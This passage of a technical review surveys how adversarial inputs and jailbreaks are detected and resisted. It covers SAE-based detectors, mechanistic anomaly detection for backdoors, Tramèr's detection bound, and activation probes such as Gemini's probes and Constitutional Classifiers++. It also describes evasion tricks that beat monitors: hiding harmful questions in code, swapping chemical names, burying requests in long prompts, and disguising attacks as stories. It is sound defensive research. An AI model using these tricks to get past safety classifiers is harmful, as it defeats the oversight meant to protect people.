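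Blurred scores fit better with an attack that disturbs many features, most of which aren't on the list, than with one that switches one named concept for another. A switch could move the score for "beard" from near 0 to near 1 without raising entropy. But Ding and colleagues tested only the one-step attack, which is weaker than PGD, so we can't tell whether a stronger attack would also blur the scores or move them from one extreme to the other.

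### Features chosen because they reveal attacks

A detector doesn't have to use concepts at all. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes one for a small vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, under attacks that make it describe something other than what the picture shows. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 entries on ordinary pictures. They then scored each entry $i$ on each picture $x$:

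$$\mathrm{score}_i(x) = \max_t a_{i,t}(x) \cdot \log\left(1 + n_i(x)\right)$$

Here $a_{i,t}$ is how active the entry is at position $t$ in the picture, and $n_i$ is the number of positions where it is active. An entry that peaks at 2 and is active at six positions scores about 3.9. The researchers kept the 256 entries whose average score rose most from clean to attacked pictures. To check a new picture, the detector counts how many of these entries are active at a typical position and raises an alarm if the count is higher than the counts for 98% of a set of clean pictures.

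The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught. "Raw activations" means a simpler detector that compares the model's activations with the averages for clean and attacked pictures.

| Detector | Same kind of picture | New kind of picture |
|---|---|---|
| SAE entries, one layer | 93.7 | 88.4 |
| SAE entries, three layers | 97.3 | 94.4 |
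| Raw activations, one layer | 93.0 | 75.1 |
| Raw activations, three layers | 98.0 | 82.2 |

The SAE helps when the type of picture changes, for example from everyday photographs to medical scans. A detector that uses only one layer has more trouble with a new kind of attack. When the researchers chose entries using an older attack and tested them on two newer ones, a layer near the language model caught only 28% to 58% of the attacks. The first vision layer caught 83% to 98%, probably because it responds to fine texture, which the attacks share. Combining three layers restored detection to nearly its usual level.

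These results provide little support for the interference account. This SAE always uses 64 entries at each position, so the number of active entries can't rise as it did for Gorton and Lewis. If attacks activated many more features, 64 entries should reproduce the activations less well, but the reconstruction error was almost the same for clean and attacked pictures. Reliable detection needed at least 128 of the selected entries, which fits the idea of an unusual combination. But a faint texture spread over the whole picture could also activate many entries together, without any overlap between concepts.

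The researchers chose the entries for their usefulness and did not name them, so the detector can check for tampering but doesn't explain the attack. Its planned false-alarm rate of 2% doesn't always hold. In one test with a single layer, it flagged about 41% of clean scans after a switch from everyday to medical pictures. Even a true 2% rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. If 1 picture in 1,000 is an attack, a detector that catches it also raises about 20 false alarms. All the tests used existing attacks, none designed to avoid this detector.

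### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection takes the idea of detection without explanation further. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, proposed it as a safeguard for advanced AI. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. Normally it predicts a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, but it could predict the same picture because a thief will tamper with the cameras. The method aims to detect that the reason has changed, even when the input looks ordinary. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* adds that people don't need to understand the reason. Adversarial inputs are an obvious test case, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) mentions them as an example of models acting on cues that their supervisors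 can't see.

The research group EleutherAI tried a simple version, described in its *mad research update*. It measured how far a picture's activations lie from the average for trusted pictures, relative to their normal spread in each direction. On an ordinary image classifier, this detected attacks with an AUC of about 0.8, depending on the layer. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it would catch only about a fifth of attacks at a 2% false-alarm rate. In its *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, the group still calls such images relatively easy to detect, but says it didn't test whether an attacker could fool the detectors.

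On an adversarially trained classifier, the same method did no better than guessing. The useful-features account would predict this, because attacks on such a network have to change larger, more recognisable features of the image. The resulting activations should then look more like those of a real member of the wrong class. The result could also have arisen simply because attacks on a robust network often fail, and a failed attack may leave nothing unusual to detect.

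Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid comparing activations. Their method changes the network's weights slightly at random, many times, and records the loss on each picture after every change. If a change happens to weaken the part of the network that detects wings, the loss should rise on all ordinary aeroplane pictures together. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor during training, so that a small pattern in the corner makes the network answer "aeroplane". The loss on a picture with that pattern shouldn't follow the others. The score for a new picture $x$ is

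$$\mathrm{Det}(x) = \underset{i}{\mathrm{Agg}}\; \mathrm{Corr}_{w}\left[\ell(z_i; w),\; \ell(x, \hat y; w)\right]$$

where $w$ stands for the changed weights, the $z_i$ are trusted pictures, $\hat y$ is the network's own answer for $x$, and $\mathrm{Agg}$ combines the correlations into one number, for example by averaging. A low score means that no trusted picture explains the answer.

This method works well against backdoors. It averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best earlier method, on a scale where 0.5 means no benefit and 1 means that the defence stops every attack without reducing accuracy. These scores use the best alarm threshold for each test, which a defender wouldn't know in advance. The method takes more compute than reading activations because it runs the network many times.

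Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must depend on weights that ordinary pictures hardly use, since otherwise it would lower the network's accuracy on them. This argument doesn't apply to useful non-robust features, because the network relies on those for ordinary pictures too. In the shelter example, weakening the weights that respond to the checkerboard would affect real dog photographs as well as a cat photograph with an attacker's checkerboard added. Adversarial inputs should therefore be harder to detect than backdoors. When the researchers mapped the correlations for a CIFAR-10 network, pictures grouped mainly by class, with clean and PGD-attacked ones in separate clusters within each class. This suggests that the attacks use some, but not all, of the mechanism that ordinary pictures use. Keenan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

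### Turning a detector into a classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved a limit on how much easier it is to notice an attack than to answer correctly despite it. His detector is a classifier that may also refuse to answer. It is robust on a picture, up to a budget $\epsilon$, if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within that budget, either refuses or labels it correctly.

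Suppose we have a detector that is robust up to 8/255 on a photograph of a cat, and an attacker changes the photograph by at most 4/255. We can recover the right label as follows:

1. Run the detector on the attacked picture. If it gives a label, use that label, which must be "cat" because the picture is within 8/255 of the original.
2. If it refuses, search all pictures within 4/255 of the attacked one for any that it doesn't refuse. At least one exists, because the original photograph is within that range and the detector labels it.
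3. Use the label of whichever picture the search finds.

The search may find a picture other than the original, but the label will still be right. If $x$ is the original, $\hat x$ the attacked picture and $x'$ the one found, then

$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat x) + d(\hat x, x') \le \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within the detector's budget, and the detector must label it "cat". The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes. If a sender writes each bit three times, a receiver can detect up to two errors in a triple, but can correct only one.

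The search would have to examine an enormous number of pictures, which makes it far too slow to use in practice, so the theorem doesn't rule out a good detector. It does let us compare a detector's claims with what the best classifiers achieve at half the budget. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data rather than of computing power, so even a slow classifier that easily beat the record would be surprising. But no one has proved that unlimited searching couldn't help.

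Tramèr compared the claims for 14 detectors with the best robust classifiers of the time. Twelve of the claims implied a classifier much more robust than any of these. One claim was 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of overall length up to 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes up to 1.45, but the best known classifier had only 30% accuracy at that length. Another claim was that a detector could withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, which would let an attacker replace one digit with another.

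Most of the 14 had faced only fixed attacks, which explains how such claims could arise. A detector can learn the marks that a few known attacks leave, but the theorem concerns every change within the budget. Records have risen since then, but the same comparison still works. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison classifies 75.28% of images correctly at 8/255, so a detector that claimed more than that at 16/255 would imply a new record. The results of Ding and colleagues can't be checked this way, because an AUC alone isn't enough for the comparison.

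Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust up to $\epsilon/2$ can be turned into a slow detector robust up to $\epsilon$. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give a different label to any picture within $\epsilon/2$ of it. Detection is therefore easier only by a factor of two in the perturbation budget. Defences with provable accuracy fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a detector had 37% at 8/255.

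The proof only works if distance is measured so that going between two pictures by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. Sticker size doesn't meet this condition. Two small stickers in opposite corners each change only a small area, but a single patch covering both would have to stretch across the picture. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the baseball on the whale or to other patches.

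Tramèr's theorem doesn't help with jailbreaks either. The number of words an attacker changes does behave like a distance, but an attacker who may change twenty words can turn a request for a bomb recipe into a request for a cake recipe, which the model shouldn't refuse. No detector could be robust in Tramèr's sense when that many changes are allowed, so we can't use the theorem to judge whether a claimed detection rate for jailbreaks is plausible.

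## Detecting jailbreaks from a language model's activations

A detector for a language model can check directly for dangerous content, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, without working out how the attacker disguised it. Probes on the model's activations can do this; they take little compute and often work well. Google has put such probes into Gemini, and Anthropic has tried one on live traffic to Claude. Training a probe takes labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests, but no one has to name the features it combines. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce features that people can try to name, but detectors built on them have mostly done worse.

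### Why false alarms matter so much

Suppose 100 out of every million requests to a chatbot are attacks, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. It catches 95 attacks, but it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless requests. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,094 flagged requests are attacks. If the chatbot refuses every flagged request, it refuses about 105 harmless requests for each attack it stops.

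Catching the other five attacks would hardly change this. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, so roughly half of all alarms would be real. A developer can also respond to an alarm by running a slower, more accurate check instead of refusing.

Even a very high AUC is a poor guide to performance at such low rates. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for the image detectors, a detector with an AUC of 0.999 catches about 98% of attacks at a 1% false-alarm rate but only about 74% at 0.01%.

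### Probes and sparse autoencoders on the same task

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful intent. They used activations from Gemma 2 9B and counted a request as harmful whether or not the model refused it. The training prompts included four jailbreaks, one of them an adversarial suffix. The hardest test used two other jailbreaks and prompts from other sources.

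The team also turned harmful prompts into harmless ones, for example by asking the model to count the words in a harmful request. A detector that only reacts to dangerous words would flag these prompts too.

An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on new prompts of familiar kinds and 0.999 on unfamiliar kinds. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and did well on familiar kinds of prompts, but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

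The researchers had expected the opposite because they thought a probe limited to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns. They suggest that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the SAE may have missed or distorted the concepts that matter. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the SAE certainly lost some information.

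The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best in this experiment. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. He would prefer a test in which people read the feature descriptions and remove the irrelevant features. Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team, replied that such a large gap in performance still suggests the SAEs had not found the right concepts.

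Marks is right that the result doesn't show that SAE features are meaningless. But for someone who only wants to detect harmful requests, the linear probe is simpler and better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with many other datasets. SAE probes did best on some of them, but adding SAE probes to a set of standard methods did not consistently improve the results.

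### What a probe can learn by accident

The DeepMind team did find one good use for SAEs. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. A probe trained on that data could have scored well by detecting punctuation, because the harmless set contained questions and the harmful set contained only instructions. The researchers removed such differences before the final comparison, so the SAE contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score, though they think they could have found the problem in other ways.

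*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a more serious case involving prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email. Standard probes caught these attacks, but in applications they had seen in training, they also flagged a median of 80% of matching conversations without the attack and 98% of harmless text that resembled an attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut these rates to 17% and 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

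The probe had apparently learned both what an attack looks like and which conversations tended to contain one. In applications it had not seen in training, matched conversations reduced false alarms of the first kind only from 57% to 22%. So although a probe doesn't need named features, its developers have to find out what it responds to, or at least test it on harmless inputs that differ from attacks as little as possible.

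### Probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because security professionals ask very similar questions for legitimate reasons. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with a simple linear probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they asked to judge each request.

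| Type of input | Selected probe | Simple linear probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmless inputs wrongly flagged** | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Security questions that resemble attacks | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Very long coding prompts | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |
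| Conversations that gradually become harmful | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 70.5% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 47.6% | 20.7% |

The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages its score over every token. If a prompt has 900,000 tokens that each score −1, and an attacker adds a 20-token request whose tokens each score +10, the average rises by only about 0.0002. The selected probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest, so the request still produces a high score.

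Keeping the highest score can cause false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of tokens and any one of them might score high. One design that kept the highest single-token scores missed none of the attacks in long prompts but flagged 44% of harmless long prompts. Training directly on long prompts also worked, but at 22 times the training cost.

None of the probes were trained on the known jailbreaks, yet the selected probe missed fewer of them than of the short attacks. It may be responding to the jailbreak text itself. If so, it might also flag harmless requests that use the same text, which none of the harmless test sets would reveal. The stories contain no standard jailbreak text. Another model wrote each one to make the attack a natural part of the plot, and the probe missed 42.5% of them. A reader could probably describe the trick in a sentence, so attacks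 that are easy for people to describe can still be hard for a probe to detect.

The selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that checks every request. The best results came from having the probe classify the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash classify the rest. This combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. They also concede that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Such attackers also defeated most published image detectors.

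### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's first system of this kind (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025) used one classifier to check the user's message and another to check the model's answer. Attackers evaded both by scattering a harmful question through harmless computer code, or by telling the model to replace the names of chemicals with innocent words, so that neither text looked dangerous by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with one classifier that checks the answer together with the message, then added a probe to reduce the computation needed.

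The probe reads activations from every layer while the model writes. Its training data label only whole exchanges, although an exchange may become harmful only near the end. Penalising the probe equally at every token would push it to treat the harmless opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the score over 16 tokens to get $\bar z_t$ and weight the penalty at each token $t$ by

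$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. With $\tau = 1$, if the score is −3 at one token and +2 at another, the weights are 0.7% and 99.3%. In a harmful exchange, the probe then pays almost nothing for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight.

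About 1.4% of attacks got past the probe in a test on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At the threshold used, the probe would refuse 0.1% of a set of real chatbot conversations. A separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 did only slightly better, and combining the two worked best because they tended to make different mistakes. The probe may work well because the model has to interpret a disguised request before it can answer, so its activations may reveal a meaning that is hard to see in the text. This would fit the evidence that some jailbroken models represent a request as harmful and comply anyway.

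In the final system, the probe checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of the two scores decides. The researchers compared it with three earlier versions:

| System | Cost (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for message and answer | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
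| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

In this paper, a serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the whole-exchange classifier but refuses slightly more traffic. The paper emphasises a drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the figure published for the original system in 2025.

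In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check. Out of a million requests, that would be 55,000, but only 500 would be refused. If those 500 included 95 of the 100 attacks in the earlier example, about one refusal in five would be justified, compared with fewer than one in a hundred.

People hired to attack the final system spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one serious weakness. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is harder to break than its predecessors. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none if discoveries are independent. At the whole-exchange classifier's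 rate, the average would be 1.8, so the difference between that system and the final one could easily be luck.

### When a threshold stops working

A detector's false-alarm rate depends on which harmless requests its developers used to set the threshold. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals, on four open models and twelve kinds of jailbreak. They set each threshold to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, then tried it on prompts from real users.

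One detector, MTK, compares a prompt at each layer with 1,600 stored examples of harmless and harmful prompts. It flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of the real users' harmless prompts, depending on the model. A linear probe on Llama 2 flagged 19.8%. Setting the thresholds with real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate closer to the target, but it also showed that a detector could have a high AUC and still miss most jailbreaks of some kinds. Changing the stored examples to catch more of one kind of jailbreak could make a detector catch fewer of another.

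A threshold can also stop working when the developer updates the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that routine updates changed an existing probe's false-alarm rate but hardly changed its AUC. Running the probe on a trusted set of harmless prompts after each update revealed most of the damaging changes, while checking the AUC missed most of them.

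### Finding the features that a jailbreak changes

An SAE may be more useful for resisting a jailbreak than for detecting one. In Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, the researchers compare the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it. For each pair, they compute

$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_t - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \tilde z_t$$

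where $T$ is the number of tokens in the request, $z_t$ holds the SAE features at token $t$ of the plain request, and $\tilde z_t$ holds them at the same token inside the jailbreak. If a feature averages 3 in the plain request and 1 in the jailbreak, its entry in $d$ is 2.

They did this for 2,020 pairs, using five jailbreaks that leave the request's wording intact. They kept features that shifted consistently in one direction and ranked them by the median shift relative to its spread. While the model answers, the method adds the average shift back to the highest-ranked features, which undoes part of the jailbreak's effect.

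The method makes the same change to every request, harmful or not, so it doesn't detect anything. Assogba and colleagues show that the procedure reduces to adding one fixed list of numbers to the activations, so the SAE is needed only to help choose those numbers. The closest alternative, contrastive activation addition, skips the SAE and adds the average difference between the activations themselves.

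The table gives safety scores out of 100 across twelve jailbreaks. For the two methods that change activations, the scores are from the safest setting that lowers the model's score by no more than 10 points on any of three tests of usefulness.

| Model | No defence | SAE features | Activation addition | Safety reminder in the prompt | OpenAI's moderation filter on requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
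| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 60.1 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 63.8 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 77.3 | 82.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 64.1 | 78.9 |

The SAE clearly improved on activation addition for Llama and Qwen, but barely did for the larger Gemma. On Llama, reminding the model to behave responsibly worked better than the SAE. The external filter did best on all four models, although the comparison doesn't count harmless requests it would wrongly block. Assogba and colleagues stress that their method can reach higher safety scores than the filter, but it does so only at settings that make the model less useful.

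The selected features also helped against unfamiliar attacks, including ones that completely reword the request. Against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps revising the request in response to the target's answers, the SAE method raised safety from 17–22 to 25–36 at the same 10-point limit. When the researchers allowed a 25-point loss, safety reached 63–68 on three models but only 34 on the larger Gemma.

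### Useful features that are hard to name

Assogba and colleagues selected SAE features without using their descriptions, because they consider automatic descriptions unreliable. Afterwards, they looked up the 25 highest-ranked features for Llama. The top one often responds to text about freedom of speech and assembly, which seems relevant. Another responds to musicians, though many of the example texts also mention danger or other sensitive topics. The descriptions of others mention healthy drinks or Java code. The researchers conclude that it is still hard to explain the model's behaviour through individual features.

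All 25 features were weaker inside the jailbreaks, and only six were active there. The researchers infer that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that the plain request activates. This agrees with the earlier finding that successful adversarial suffixes lower the refusal signal. But the researchers measured features only on the tokens of the original request, so they couldn't detect features that a jailbreak activates in the text it adds.

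Some of the suppressed features might also simply be responding to one general property, such as how close the request is to the start of the prompt, which changes when a long jailbreak comes first. Of the twelve highest-ranked features, eleven have nearly the same average activity in plain requests, between 10.7 and 11.2, although their descriptions have nothing in common. Putting the same requests inside long, harmless text would test this explanation. The success against reworded requests suggests that not all the features in the full set just respond to position, since effective defence usually took tens to hundreds of them.

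A feature can therefore be useful for defence even if a person can't recognise it. Kumar and Ahuja could restore a refusal with about 6 to 12 features, but they chose a new set for each jailbreak, while this method uses the same set for all of them.

### Passing activations through an SAE

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* reports an even simpler defence that selects no features. The researchers replaced the activations at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstruction of them. They then searched for new adversarial suffixes against the altered models, so the attacks took the SAE into account. Across six models, GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% to 19.05%. The median for BEAST, a search method that doesn't use gradients, fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

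Suffixes made for unaltered models also worked less well on altered ones, especially when the SAE used few features per token. On Gemma 2 9B, 0.9% of these suffixes succeeded when the SAE used about 11 features per token, compared with 21.2% when it used about 310. The researchers suggest that the SAE acts as a bottleneck that blocks some of the small changes an attack depends on.

This is consistent with the interference account, in which an attack makes many slight changes to overlapping features. An SAE that keeps only 11 features would discard most of those changes. But it would also discard much else, and the resulting loss of accuracy could disrupt a finely tuned suffix however the suffix works. The DeepMind team found that reconstruction also loses some information about harmful intent, so a developer using both defences would do better to place the probe before the SAE.

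### How stable SAE readings are

If developers want to monitor a model by reading its SAE features, those features shouldn't change much when the meaning of the input stays the same. But in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found that replacing one word with a synonym changed about 30% of the most active features on average. A single token chosen to disturb the SAE changed about 70% to 80% of them, and a token chosen to imitate an unrelated text could nearly double the number of features shared with that text.

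Individual features were steadier under ordinary rewording. None of the synonyms switched any of the tracked features on or off, although deliberately chosen tokens could switch off about 90% of them. A developer who watches one well-tested feature may therefore have little trouble with everyday variation in wording, but a list of the most active features is a poor summary of what a text is about.

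The same deliberate changes barely affected a linear probe for harmful requests. The share of harmful requests it missed rose by 2.3 percentage points on Gemma 2 2B, by 0.8 on Gemma 2 9B and not at all on Llama 3 8B. The activations evidently still contained the information about harm after the SAE's list of features had changed. But the researchers chose these tokens to disturb the SAE, so the result doesn't show how well the probe would work against changes aimed at it.
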